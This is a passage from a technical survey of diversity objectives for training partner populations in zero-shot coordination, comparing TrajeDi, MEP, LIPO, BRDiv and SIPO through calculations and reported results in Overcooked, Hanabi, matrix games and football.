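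$$\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\ln\frac{\delta_{i,t}(\tau)}{\bar\delta_t(\tau)}\right].$$

At $\gamma=1$, every action has full weight whichever step the kernel is centred on, and the formula is exactly the JSD over trajectories. At $\gamma=0$, only the action at step $t$ counts, and it contributes $\ln\pi_i(a\mid s)-\ln\bar\pi(a\mid s)$. MEP's bonus for a step was $-\ln\bar\pi(a\mid s)$. The added term, $\ln\pi_i(a\mid s)$, averages to minus the policy's own entropy, so it removes MEP's reward for noise. For any $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, the total lies between zero and $\ln n$.

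### Noise alone earns nothing

Unlike population entropy, JSD does not reward pure noise. If all the policies are identical, every kernel equals the average kernel, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero for every $\gamma$ and any amount of randomness. TrajeDi therefore gives no bonus to the five random clones that earned the maximum bonus from MEP, or to identical cooks who wait by pressing useless buttons at random.

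In the eight-action game, population entropy was higher for two identical noisy policies on convention A than for a pair with one fixed policy on each convention. JSD reverses this order, giving zero to the first pair and 0.693 to the second. The bonus therefore no longer rewards randomness, though it doesn't penalise randomness that leaves the policies distinguishable. But JSD also gives 0.693 to two policies that play different fixed variants of A, which a teammate can treat alike, so the bonus still doesn't distinguish a new convention from a variant of the same one.

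Sarkar and colleagues group TrajeDi with other measures of "statistical diversity" and trace the problem to the missing task reward. They argue that a good measure would penalise variation that is irrelevant to the task, which a formula can't identify if it leaves out the score. Under such measures, their two teams with the same division of labour but different walking routes count as entirely different. In *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*, Szot, Jain and colleagues (2023) train two simulated robots to tidy a house together. They consider bonuses based on action probabilities a poor fit because different actions can lead to the same state, so they instead train a second network to distinguish the partners by their history of states. This method would ignore a useless button press but would still count a different walking route as a difference.

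### Saturation

The trajectory JSD measures how much an entire episode reveals about which policy played it. It reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when an observer could always identify the policy from the episode. Further differences between the policies then do not increase it.

A single irrelevant action can maximize the bonus for two policies. Suppose two cooks behave identically for 400 steps, except that at one moment, facing an empty counter with empty hands, one always presses "stay" and the other always presses "interact". Neither could have produced the other's trajectory, so their JSD is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, the same as for two cooks who circulate in opposite directions. If one of these two cooks also switched direction, the bonus wouldn't rise. The bonus is almost as easy to saturate with a larger population. Three harmless two-way choices allow eight combinations, so five policies can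 each have a different one and reach $\ln 5$.

The difference doesn't even have to be consistent. Suppose that at every step there are two equivalent actions, and one cook picks them 60/40 while the other picks them 40/60. The KL divergence is only 0.081 nats per step, but it adds up to about 32 nats over 400 steps. By then, an observer who counts the actions would name the wrong cook less than once in 10,000 episodes. The trajectory JSD reaches about 0.64 after 100 steps and is within 0.001 of its maximum after 400. Although noise alone earns nothing, these two nearly random cooks earn almost the full bonus because their action probabilities differ slightly.

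Lupu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warn that in a setting with many near-identical optimal policies, those policies could saturate the objective with trajectories that "differ only in trivial ways", such as a single action in a long sequence. They propose lowering $\gamma$ and call the ability to do so crucial in such settings.

### Whether a lower gamma helps

The table shows the results of applying the remedy to the two kinds of trivial difference. In the first column of values, the cooks differ at one step in the middle of the episode, where each takes its own action with probability 0.999. In the second, they have the 60/40 and 40/60 habits throughout. The maximum possible value is 0.693. All values are calculated from the formula, some by approximation.

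| $\gamma$ | One differing action in 400 | 60/40 against 40/60 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Lowering $\gamma$ deals with the case that Lupu and colleagues describe. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a single odd action earns about a tenth of the maximum bonus, and at $\gamma = 0$ it earns almost nothing. These results depend on the probability of 0.999. If neither cook ever took the other's action, the kernel of the other cook would be exactly zero at any $\gamma$ above 0, and the bonus would stay at its maximum. The steady habit also loses most of its value at low $\gamma$, but is still worth more than the single action.

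However, the values in the table don't depend on whether the differing action is trivial. At $\gamma=0$, a single action that commits a player to a convention would earn the same 0.002 as a useless button press. A low $\gamma$ in effect weights a difference by the number of steps it takes up. Suppose two cooks in Coordination Ring each stand at the bottom-left corner with an onion 20 times per episode. One always turns clockwise there and the other anticlockwise, but everywhere else both would keep going whichever way they were heading. At $\gamma=0$ this earns $20/400\times 0.693$, or 0.035. If they instead circulate in the same direction but spend 100 steps waiting at a counter, one pressing "stay" and the other "interact", they earn 0.173, five times as much, although their teammates would see no difference.

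Lowering $\gamma$ does leave some incentive to find further differences. At $\gamma=1$ the waiting cooks already have the full bonus, so learning opposite directions would gain them nothing more, whereas at $\gamma=0$ it would gain them another 0.035. But lowering $\gamma$ can't make that incentive favour the differences that matter to a teammate.

It also brings back a weakness of MEP. To compare kernels, the program has to evaluate every policy along trajectories that only one of them produced. At $\gamma=1$ this does little harm. A policy that would have turned the other way at the corner has already assigned the trajectory a tiny probability, so its untrained outputs in the states that follow hardly matter. At $\gamma=0$ the program scores each state separately, so those outputs count in full.

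Several later methods still measure diversity over single actions. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) replaces the divergence between trajectory distributions with one between policies because the trajectory version takes too much computation. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds the JSD of the policies in each visited state to the reward. It also keeps an archive of past partners, describes each by the list of scores it earns with the current agents, and discards one of any two partners whose lists are too similar. Two cooks who differ only in useless button presses would have the same list, so one would be discarded.

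### How the joint loss treats conventions

Maximising JSD alone does not favour two conventions over two variants of one. TrajeDi's full loss also includes the cooperator's score with each partner, and in the eight-action game this makes it favour the two variants, which is the wrong preference if the goal is a varied population.

In the population with one fixed policy on A and one on B, each partner scores 1 with its own copy. The game lasts one step, so the cooperator has to choose a convention without watching its partner first. If it chooses A, it scores 1 with the A player, 0 with the B player and 1 with its own copy, and the total inside the brackets is $4+0.693\alpha$. If both partners play different variants of A, the cooperator scores 1 with each of them and with its own copy, and the total is $5+0.693\alpha$. Every term is then at its maximum, so no population can do better, whatever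 the weight $\alpha$. TrajeDi's objective is therefore highest when both partners follow the same convention and a teammate needn't tell them apart, whereas MEP's was highest for a noisy population that contained both conventions.

A second convention incurs a penalty because the cooperator cannot adapt. In a longer game, the cooperator could spend a few steps finding out which partner it has, and would lose much less by training with both. The pressure towards a single convention should therefore be weaker in Overcooked, and would be strongest early in training, before the cooperator has learned to adapt.

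### The matrix game

The same pull explains the result of Lupu and colleagues' simplest experiment. One player picks a row of a 10-by-10 table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. Ten cells contain a 1. Eight of them lie along the diagonal in rows 3 to 10, and some of the cells next to these eight contain 0.02. The other two are in rows 1 and 2, both in column 1.

Players who have not trained together should aim for column 1, because when the column player picks it, either of two rows earns the full point. Every other solution requires one exact row and one exact column. But a pair in self-play gets 1 from any of the ten cells, so it has no reason to prefer the two in column 1.

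Lupu and colleagues trained 50 populations of two partners with the TrajeDi bonus, each with its own cooperator. They compared these cooperators with 50 whose populations had trained without the bonus, and with 50 agents trained on their own. All three groups reached the best possible score in self-play. In cross-play, the cooperators trained with the bonus did as well as in self-play, while the other two groups did only slightly better than chance. Those two groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that without a bonus the partners and their cooperator settle on one convention together, like a single self-play agent.

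The bonus works so well here because the loss favors partners that differ from each other but can still score well with the same cooperator. Two identical partners allow full scores but have a JSD of zero. Two partners on different diagonal cells have the maximum JSD, but one cooperator can't score well with both. Only a row-1 partner and a row-2 partner that both use column 1 meet both conditions. That population has the highest total for any positive $\alpha$, and its cooperator learns the solution that strangers should choose.

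Column 1 is the best response to both rows, so a teammate can ignore the difference between the partners that make this work, and they are not strategically distinct. TrajeDi succeeds in the matrix game because it rewards such harmless differences, which steers training towards the convention with the most room for them. This is a clever way to choose a convention when both sides have agreed on the training method, but a person who arrives with another convention has made no such agreement. The result also isn't evidence that the bonus fills a population with different conventions. The game can't test the choice of $\gamma$ either, since with a single action there are no neighbouring actions to discount.

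Lupu and colleagues' poster for the paper includes a corridor task built on the same idea. The task has three optimal policies in self-play, but only one is suitable for playing with strangers.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a much harder test. The experiment started with a pool of agents trained with Other-Play, a method Hu and colleagues developed that uses a game's known symmetries to avoid arbitrary choices between equivalent moves. Scores are out of 25, with the margins Lupu and colleagues report.

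| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Other-Play agents | 24.24 ± 0.02 | 23.65 ± 0.06 |
| Cooperator trained with a pool of them | 24.17 ± 0.04 | 23.66 ± 0.07 |
| Cooperator trained with a pool and TrajeDi | 24.22 ± 0.01 | 24.09 ± 0.02 |

Training with a pool made no difference by itself. With the bonus, the cross-play score rose by 0.43 points, and the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 0.51 to 0.13. The error margins are small enough that chance is unlikely to explain these results. So the bonus can be useful in a long game with hidden information, despite the arguments about saturation.

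But the gain is at the top of the scale, since Other-Play had already removed most of the problem that left some self-play agents with 2.52 points in cross-play. Each cooperator was also tested with cooperators trained by the same method, so a higher score could mean that they had learned to handle more conventions or that they had all moved towards the same one. The matrix game shows that the loss can make cooperators converge in this way. We can't tell from the two scores in each row which explanation is right. Testing the cooperators with people, or with partners trained by a different method, would give better evidence of whether they had become flexible.

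### The variance objection and the results in Overcooked

Zhao and colleagues raise a different objection, about how TrajeDi estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policies. TrajeDi uses importance sampling over trajectories, which takes episodes from one policy to estimate something about another and weights each episode by how much more or less likely the other policy was to produce it. The weight for a whole trajectory is a product of one ratio per step, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the variance of the resulting gradient could be unbounded.

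For the 60/40 and 40/60 cooks, each step multiplies the weight by 1.5 or by two thirds. After 400 steps the weight still has a mean of 1, but its variance is about $6\times 10^{26}$, because a few episodes that almost never happen have enormous weights. An estimate from any realistic number of episodes would be useless. A lower $\gamma$ would help, because the exponents would bring the ratios from distant steps closer to 1. MEP avoids the problem by adding its bonus to the reward for each step.

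The Hanabi result shows that TrajeDi can work in practice despite the variance problem. That problem also doesn't affect which populations score well under the objective. Variance may keep TrajeDi from reaching its optimum, but because of saturation, that optimum may not be worth reaching.

In the matrix game, Zhao and colleagues report that cooperators trained with MEP populations reached high self-play and cross-play scores sooner than those trained with TrajeDi. In Overcooked, their MEP cooperator outperformed TrajeDi's with the human proxy in all five layouts, and with people on average. Both methods used the same population size and the same kinds of snapshots, but MEP also trains its cooperator more often with the partners that are hardest for it to work with. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the best results required both this and the entropy bonus, so the comparison doesn't show that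 entropy is a better bonus than divergence.

Several values of $\gamma$ were tried for TrajeDi in Overcooked, and the best was 1, even though a trivial difference most easily uses up the whole bonus at that setting. This suggests that lowering $\gamma$ is not a ready fix. Perhaps lower values replaced one kind of trivial difference with another, or saturation wasn't what limited the cooperator's score with the proxy. We can't tell from the scores, because they measure the cooperator's performance and not how its partners differ.

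### TrajeDi and JSD in 2026

Researchers still use both TrajeDi and simpler JSD bonuses, usually together with another source of variety. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) combine TrajeDi with varied reward shaping, which gives an agent extra points for intermediate steps to make a long task easier to learn. Their six incentives in Overcooked include rewards for placing an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and standing near the dish dispenser, and each has a weight from 0 to 10. They choose ten sets of weights, train a TrajeDi population and cooperator with each set, and let the ten cooperators vote on every action.

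The result was tested with partners trained by an ordinary multi-agent method under other, randomly chosen weights. The table gives the reward for the task itself in three kitchens. Its last column shows the best of four ways of choosing the weights.

| Kitchen | TrajeDi | Ten TrajeDi cooperators voting, same incentives | Ten voting, varied incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 131.4 |
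| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 59.3 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 78.5 |

Voting accounts for much of the gain over plain TrajeDi. Varied incentives add another 64 to 119 percent over the populations in the middle column, which had the same divergence bonus. That fits the bonus's weakness, which is that any detectable difference raises JSD. An agent that earns extra for handling dishes, by contrast, has a reason to do a different job from one that earns extra for filling pots. But more variety in the weights didn't reliably help. Choosing them at random gave the largest average spread and the worst scores of the four methods in two of the three kitchens. A method that used a small network to predict which weights would score well had the smallest spread, yet it came first in Random0_Medium and Unident_S and second in Random3.

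The test also favours varied incentives, because the test partners differed in their incentives. Powell and colleagues measured how much the weights varied but not whether the partners divided the work differently, and they didn't test with people.

*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) uses JSD to build a training pool of 16 self-play partners. The divergence is meant to supply different styles of play, and snapshots from earlier in training supply different levels of skill. The cooperator chooses among a few learned skills as it plays, and in the Coordination Ring sessions the paper describes, it adapted to a person who moved clockwise or anticlockwise. In the paper's study with 24 people, it outscored an earlier method of the same kind in all five layouts, including 60 to 46 in the ring.

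All the methods Ahmad and colleagues compared trained with the same pool, so the comparison of cooperators is fair but doesn't show how much JSD contributed. The simulated test partners came from a separate pool made by the same procedure. The new cooperator scored lower with the human proxy than with these partners in every layout, dropping from 115 to 97 in the ring and from 60 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the drop to the proxy, which tends to repeat a dominant action or get stuck. The drop could equally mean that partners made by one procedure resemble each other more than they resemble people.

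## Where training puts the variation and how many conventions it finds

Many different populations can earn the same diversity bonus, so the bonus alone doesn't determine which one training produces. The partners are also trained to maximise the task reward, so a population that earns the bonus without losing reward has a higher combined total. Variation therefore tends to collect in choices that don't affect the reward. Switching to another convention can also leave the final reward unchanged, but a policy that switches gradually usually earns less along the way.

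### Randomness collects where choices are cheap

Take a single policy with a bonus for its own entropy. Let $Q(a)$ be the expected return after action $a$, later bonuses included. The best policy in that state chooses actions in proportion to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\alpha}}.$$

Actions with the same return, such as pressing either of two useless buttons, get the same probability however small the entropy weight $\alpha$ is. If one action returns 0.1 less than another, the policy takes it $\exp(-0.1/\alpha)$ times as often. This ratio is 0.00005 at a weight of 0.01 and 0.08 at 0.04, so a fourfold increase in the weight makes the worse action about 1,800 times as likely relative to the better one.

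In Overcooked, pressing a useless button often doesn't lower the score unless it wastes time. Without the bonus, Zhao and colleagues' Counter Circuit population earned 129 points in 400 steps, or about 0.32 points per step. If a cook is holding up the next soup, an idle step loses roughly that much. Even at a bonus weight of 0.04, the best policy would then idle only about 0.0003 times as often as it acted usefully. But a cook with nothing to do until a pot finishes has up to 20 steps in which its choice of button doesn't affect the score.

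MEP applies its bonus to the average policy instead. If every member of the population faces the same returns, the formula gives the best average policy, and any set of policies with that average does equally well. The task reward therefore pushes variation towards the useless buttons, but doesn't determine whether that variation is noise or fixed habits. A divergence bonus does require the habits to differ, but the task reward again favours differences that don't affect the score.

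Trained networks don't reach these optima. Zhao and colleagues' populations kept about a nat of entropy with no bonus, so the formula predicts the direction of the bonus's effect better than it predicts how much noise remains.

### The valley between two conventions

A convention is harder to price, because in self-play the value of an action depends on how often the policy's own copy takes it.

Suppose two players choose A or B at the same time and earn 1 point if they match. A policy that plays B with probability $p$ scores $p^2+(1-p)^2$ with its copy. Write $m$ for the gap between the probabilities of the two conventions, and the score becomes $(1+m^2)/2$. Now add $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, counted once although both players use the policy. Widening the gap raises the score at rate $m$ and lowers the entropy at rate $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+m}{1-m}$. The two effects balance when

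$$m=\frac{\alpha}{2}\ln\frac{1+m}{1-m}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad m=\tanh(m/\alpha).$$

A gap of zero always solves this equation. When $\alpha<1$, a positive gap also solves it and is the better solution, so the policy mostly follows one convention. When $\alpha\ge 1$, zero is the only solution, and the policy chooses between the two conventions with equal probability.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Probability of the less common convention | Self-play score |
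|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | practically 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.958 |
| 0.75 | 0.112 | 0.801 |
| 0.9 | 0.237 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zhao and colleagues used a weight of at most 0.04 for their final populations. With rewards on the scale of this game, that weight would not make a policy choose randomly between conventions, and it would do little to spread several policies across them.

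Suppose both policies in a population of two play A, and the second gradually switches to B. The full switch raises the population entropy from 0 to 0.693 and leaves the average score at 1. Halfway through, the second policy matches its copy only half the time, so the average score has fallen by 0.25, while at a weight of 0.04 the bonus has risen by only 0.022. The weight would have to exceed about 0.56 for the sum of score and bonus to rise throughout the switch.

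Learning algorithms of this kind improve a policy's objective in small steps, so the result depends on where the policy starts. With the first policy fixed on A and no bonus, the second ends up on A if it starts by playing A more than 50 percent of the time. A bonus weight of 0.04 raises this cutoff to 51.1 percent, and a weight of 0.01 raises it to 50.3 percent. Counting the entropy of both players would double the effective weight and halve the thresholds of 1 and 0.56, but the cutoff would still be close to 50 percent.

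In the eight-action game, where each convention has four variants, training therefore reaches noise much more easily than a second convention. A policy can spread over all four variants of A without its score ever falling. Two policies that start with independent random leanings end up on different conventions about half the time, with or without a small bonus. The bonus mainly adds noise around the conventions they would have learned without it.

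MEP's maximum bonus, about 7 points per episode at a weight of 0.01 and 29 at 0.04, requires maximum entropy at every step. A new convention earns much less if it affects only a few decisions. Suppose all five policies turn clockwise at the corner of Coordination Ring, 20 times per episode, and one switches to anticlockwise. Those 20 decisions earn it a bonus of 0.32 points per episode at a weight of 0.01, or 1.29 at 0.04. If it collides with its own copy while learning the new direction, losing one 20-point soup every 62 episodes would cancel the smaller bonus. This estimate excludes whatever the policy earns in the states that follow.

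In real training, random variation between episodes can carry a policy across a shallow valley. The entropy bonus also keeps policies exploring early on, which may help them find a convention that needs a long sequence of correct moves. So the bonus may add some conventions, but the calculation gives no reason to expect many at the weights MEP used.

### Leaving it to the random seed

If a run's starting point largely determines which convention it reaches, a population's variety depends on how many runs it contains and how evenly they divide among the conventions. Five policies that each fall into one of two conventions with equal probability will all agree one time in sixteen. If one convention attracts 90 percent of runs, all five will agree 59 percent of the time.

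AIhub's *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL* (2022) describes a small coordination game in which a policy-gradient learner, one that adjusts its action probabilities directly, provably finds an optimal policy. Which optimal pattern it finds can depend heavily on where it starts. According to Teiletche and colleagues, when self-play runs reach the same convention, the partner population is nearly degenerate, and the cooperator ends up as brittle as a single self-play agent.

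One way to find more conventions is to train more runs. *ConventionPlay* (2026) builds its partner pool from independent runs with different seeds, and reports enough behavioural diversity without a special bonus. It uses 40 runs in a matrix game that it divides into eight conventions. If all eight were equally likely, a pool of that size would miss any given one only about 0.5 percent of the time. *ConventionPlay* acknowledges that random starts don't guarantee a set of incompatible policies. Conventions in real tasks are also rarely equally easy to learn, and 40 runs would miss a convention that attracts one run in a hundred about two-thirds of the time.

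In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), larger populations helped the paper's own method but not the existing population-based methods. The paper tests matrix games with dimensions from 10 to 100 and populations of up to 30. At a fixed population size, all the algorithms did worse as the games grew. These results are scores rather than counts of conventions, so they don't show whether the extra partners were duplicates or the cooperator failed to use them.

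### LIPO's landmarks and recipes

In *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) test LIPO on tasks whose solutions can be counted directly. LIPO trains pairs of policies to score well together and badly with members of other pairs. Like Sarkar and colleagues, Charakorn et al. object to diversity measures that leave out the task's goal, because such measures may produce "only variations of the same solution".

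Charakorn and colleagues first tested LIPO on a one-step matrix game, where each solution is a known set of matching choices, and then on Point Mass Rendezvous, where two agents have to meet at a landmark. They report that LIPO found more solutions than the baselines in both versions of each game, and that it was also better at finding solutions that earn less than the best one. A person may still prefer one of these lower-earning solutions, but agents in ordinary self-play earn more by abandoning them, and a small bonus for acting differently may not make up for the lost reward.

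In the rendezvous version with four landmarks, four LIPO pairs found all four. Charakorn and colleagues then added a mutual-information term, which makes each policy vary its behaviour with an extra random input so that an observer can recover the input. The agents' paths varied more, but they still went to the same four landmarks. This shows how much variation an information measure can add within a convention, but it doesn't test whether mutual information can discover conventions, because there were no landmarks left to find.

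LIPO also left some duplicates. In an Overcooked variant with several recipes, Charakorn and colleagues list the preferences of the eight pairs from one run:

| Preferred dish | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Tomato and carrot salad | 2 |
| Chopped lettuce | 2 |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 1 |
| Chopped onion | 1 |
| Chopped lettuce or chopped tomato | 1 |
| Any of four single-ingredient dishes | 1 |

The eight pairs have six different preferences, some of which overlap. A teammate may need to act on a difference in preferred dish, since it affects which ingredients are useful. Two pairs that both make lettuce could still divide the chopping and serving differently, which the list wouldn't show. Charakorn and colleagues found that cooperators trained with LIPO populations in this game were more robust than those trained with the baselines' populations.

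### BRDiv against five versions of TrajeDi

Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) present a method called BRDiv in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*. It rewards each partner for doing well with its own best response and badly with the best responses to other partners. They call two partners superficially different if one best response works for both, so the term means nearly the opposite of strategically distinct.

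The baselines were TrajeDi with discounts of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, independent training runs with no diversity bonus, and Any-Play, which rewards partners when a classifier can tell them apart. Rahman and colleagues ran each method with five seeds and trained every cooperator by the same procedure. They trained each TrajeDi partner with its own best response and left out the original loss's shared cooperator, which pulls partners towards a single convention. The experiment therefore isolates the divergence bonus better, but it does not test TrajeDi as Lupu and colleagues designed it.

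The simplest task was Cooperative Reaching, in which two agents have to meet in a corner of a 5-by-5 grid. Two corners are worth 1 point and two are worth 0.75. Each method generated four partners, enough for one per corner. In one baseline's example population, several partners went to the same corner and none went to the upper-left or lower-right. BRDiv's example population covered all four corners. BRDiv's cooperator also had the highest average return with all but two of 11 hand-written partners, which chose their corners in different ways. Those two follow the cooperator around, so a cooperator can do well with them even if it knows only one corner.

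The second task was to collect three objects, which both agents had to lift together. There are six possible orders, and each method generated six partners. BRDiv's partners covered all six orders. Its cooperator beat the baselines overall and did worse than them with only one of the ten hand-written partners. That partner headed for the object nearest the midpoint between the two agents, so it too adjusted to what the cooperator did.

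In both tasks, populations with higher BRDiv scores produced better cooperators, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. Some baseline runs scored high without being trained to, while other runs of the same methods scored low. If the starting point matters more than the bonus, scores should vary between seeds in this way. The correlations don't reflect partner distinctness alone, because the score also counts how well each partner does with its own best response.

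Rahman and colleagues also conclude that tuning TrajeDi's discount prevented superficial differences less effectively than training on BRDiv directly. This is one of the few direct tests of the remedy Lupu and colleagues proposed, and the result fits the earlier calculations.

The result reversed in the third task, Simple Cooking. Two chefs chop a tomato, blend a carrot, put both on a plate and deliver it, earning 0.25 points per stage. Each method generated eight partners. BRDiv's partners differed in who did which job and in what order, but its cooperator scored lower than the baselines' cooperators when paired with the hand-written partners, many of which could do only part of the task. The table shows how long each method's partners took to finish the dish with their own best responses.

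| Method | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| BRDiv | 17–20 |
| Independent runs | 18–29 |
| Any-Play | 30–35 |
| TrajeDi, discount 0 | 18–25 |
| TrajeDi, discount 0.25 | 65–158 |
| TrajeDi, discount 0.5 | 85–233 |
| TrajeDi, discount 0.75 | 53–161 |
| TrajeDi, discount 1 | 20–28 |

At the three intermediate discounts, TrajeDi's partners took at least twice as long as BRDiv's, and often several times as long. Rahman and colleagues saw TrajeDi and Any-Play partners put an item on a counter and pick it up again, or stop working altogether. This is probably because a finished dish earns 1 point whether it takes 20 steps or 150, so a delay reduces the return only through the discounting of later rewards. In standard Overcooked, the same delay would leave less time to make more soups. Partners could therefore vary how they idled with little loss of reward, and bonuses that encouraged this produced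 weak partners. Rahman and colleagues think that these partners prepared the cooperator to finish the job alone.

BRDiv and LIPO don't always cover every solution either. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) constructs a version of the corner game with different rewards. In that version, both objectives are higher when two corners have two partners each than when each of the four corners has one, for any positive weight on incompatibility.

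### Counting football strategies

The experiments above compare partners by their best responses. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) start instead from the problem that policies which look the same to a human observer can have very different action probabilities.

They illustrate it with an agent that crosses a 5-by-5 grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Two routes zigzag along the diagonal and a third follows the edge. To a person, the two zigzags look alike. The trajectory JSD is at its maximum both for the two zigzags and for a zigzag and the edge route. At a discount of 0, the two zigzags score 1/2 and a zigzag and the edge route score 1/8, which wrongly ranks the zigzags as the more different pair. These values fit the fraction of the eight moves in each route at which both routes are in the same state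 but go different ways. This happens four times for the two zigzags and once for a zigzag and the edge route, which share no further choices after they separate. A measure of the distance between the states visited ranks the pairs as a person would, with 5.7 for the two zigzags and 11.3 for a zigzag and the edge route.

Their second example comes from Google Research Football, a simulated football game. A player far from the ball can choose any action without affecting the attack, so randomising that player's actions can produce a high diversity score. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) adds that trivial differences are a particular problem with several agents, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Policy Diversity for Cooperative Agents* (2023) lets the designer choose which agents must act differently from earlier policies. The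 designer could therefore exclude an idle player if they know which player will be idle.

Fu and colleagues' own method, SIPO, trains policies one after another and requires each to visit states far enough from those of the earlier policies. They measured distance with either a fixed formula (RBF) or a learned one (WD). To compare methods in football, they trained four policies per run and counted the different routes the ball took between players. The table gives the average count over three seeds, with the win percentage in brackets where they report it. In the first task, three attackers face one defender; the other two use full teams.

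| Method | Three against one | Counter-attack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, no bonus | 2.7 (92) | 1.7 (50) | 2.0 (71) |
| RSPO, an earlier method based on action differences | 2.0 (94) | 2.0 (76) | 1.6 (23) |
| SIPO with an action-based bonus instead | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| SIPO, fixed distance | 3.0 (93) | 3.3 (70) | 2.7 (72) |
| SIPO, learned distance | 3.0 (82) | 3.0 (41) | 3.0 (56) |

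The third row is the closest to MEP. Its bonus is $-\ln\pi_j(a\mid s)$ for an earlier policy $j$, whereas MEP uses the average policy of the whole population. This bonus did about as well as changing the seed, better in the counter-attack and worse at the corner. It produced nearly identical policies, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the game's duplicate actions.

Most gaps in the table are small given only three seeds and standard deviations of up to 0.8. Four policies can find at most four routes, which also compresses the differences. When Fu and colleagues trained ten policies in the three-against-one task, SIPO found 5.7 routes with the learned distance and 4.3 with the fixed one, while RSPO found 2.3. SIPO's extra routes sometimes came with fewer wins, most clearly with the learned distance in the corner task.

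Comparing states can also mislead. Fu and colleagues first tried to measure diversity by the entropy of the states a population visited. Four reseeded policies that kept passing to the same player scored 0.0397, higher than the 0.0378 of four SIPO policies with four different passing routes. Small differences in where players stood outweighed the difference in who received the ball. An idle player wandering the pitch could presumably raise a state-based score in the same way. Fu and colleagues trained whole teams and did not test them with unfamiliar teammates, so their counts are evidence of different team plans but don't measure how well a new teammate would cope.

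Rewarding action differences worked better when every action mattered. In two combat scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft, both agents took part in the attack, and state entropy was a more reasonable measure because different plans used different parts of the map. RSPO scored 0.070 on the harder map, close to the 0.072 of SIPO with the fixed distance, and 0.032 compared with 0.038 on the easier one. RSPO also matched that version of SIPO in the variety of gaits it produced for a simulated humanoid, measured by joint forces, but its walkers earned less than half as much reward.

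Szot and colleagues call their state-based bonus for house-tidying robots Behavior Diversity Play. They found that earlier zero-shot methods failed to produce varied coordination during training. They report that a robot trained with their bonus had 35 percent higher success and 32 percent higher efficiency than the baselines when working with new partners in unfamiliar houses. These figures measure the trained robot's performance and don't show how many ways its training partners divided the work.

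### Training together or one at a time

Even a good measure of difference may not produce the intended population if the optimisation fails. Fu and colleagues tested this with one agent on a plane with several landmarks, where reaching any landmark earned 1 point. They trained as many policies as there were landmarks, either all together with a minimum distance between every pair of policies, or one after another with a minimum distance from the earlier policies. With four landmarks, joint training found an average of 2.0 landmarks over six seeds, and training in sequence found 3.5. With five, the averages were 2.2 and 4.5.

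Four policies that each picked one of four landmarks at random would cover 2.7 on average, and five policies with five landmarks would cover 3.4. Joint training covered fewer, even though it explicitly required the policies to be a certain distance apart. According to Fu and colleagues, it converged only when the policies explored very little, and otherwise diverged or learned too slowly. Sequential training worked with more exploration, so each new policy kept searching until it found a landmark that the earlier ones hadn't taken. MEP and TrajeDi also train their partners together, but they may avoid some of this instability because they add a bonus to the objective instead of enforcing a distance between every pair.

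## How human partners differ and how much of it the populations cover

Corners, landmarks and passing routes are easy to count, but a population that contains all of them may still leave a cooperator unprepared if people differ in other ways. There is little data on how people differ in Overcooked. The four relevant studies had between 40 and 114 players each. They were designed to compare cooperators, so they recorded how people play with agents, not with each other.

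### Pots, plates and onions

Carroll and colleagues found that people, unlike self-play agents, had no fixed direction of travel. Strouse and colleagues found that people also had little preference between pots. They had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with various agents. For the layouts with two pots, they scored how unevenly a player used them, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one. People scored 0.14, roughly a 57-43 split. The Fictitious Co-Play cooperator scored 0.11, and every other agent strongly preferred one pot.

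If that 0.14 is an average over individual players, people don't divide into those who always use the left pot and those who always use the right. A population in which half the partners always use one pot and half always use the other would match the overall split, but none of its members would cook like a typical participant. On this measure, a partner that uses both pots is closer to a person than one that always uses the same pot. This favours MEP, which rewards mixing, over TrajeDi, which doesn't. However, a person presumably picks whichever pot is free or nearby, and a partner that chooses at random would get the same score.

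*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) has the only figures on how players' habits affect a cooperator's score. Forty people from a university each played 20 games in the five standard layouts. They played with three cooperators, each trained with partners from a different method. The methods were LIPO, CoMeDi (Sarkar and colleagues) and XPM-WM, a new method that does much of its training in a learned simulation of the kitchen. All three train partners to score badly with one another.

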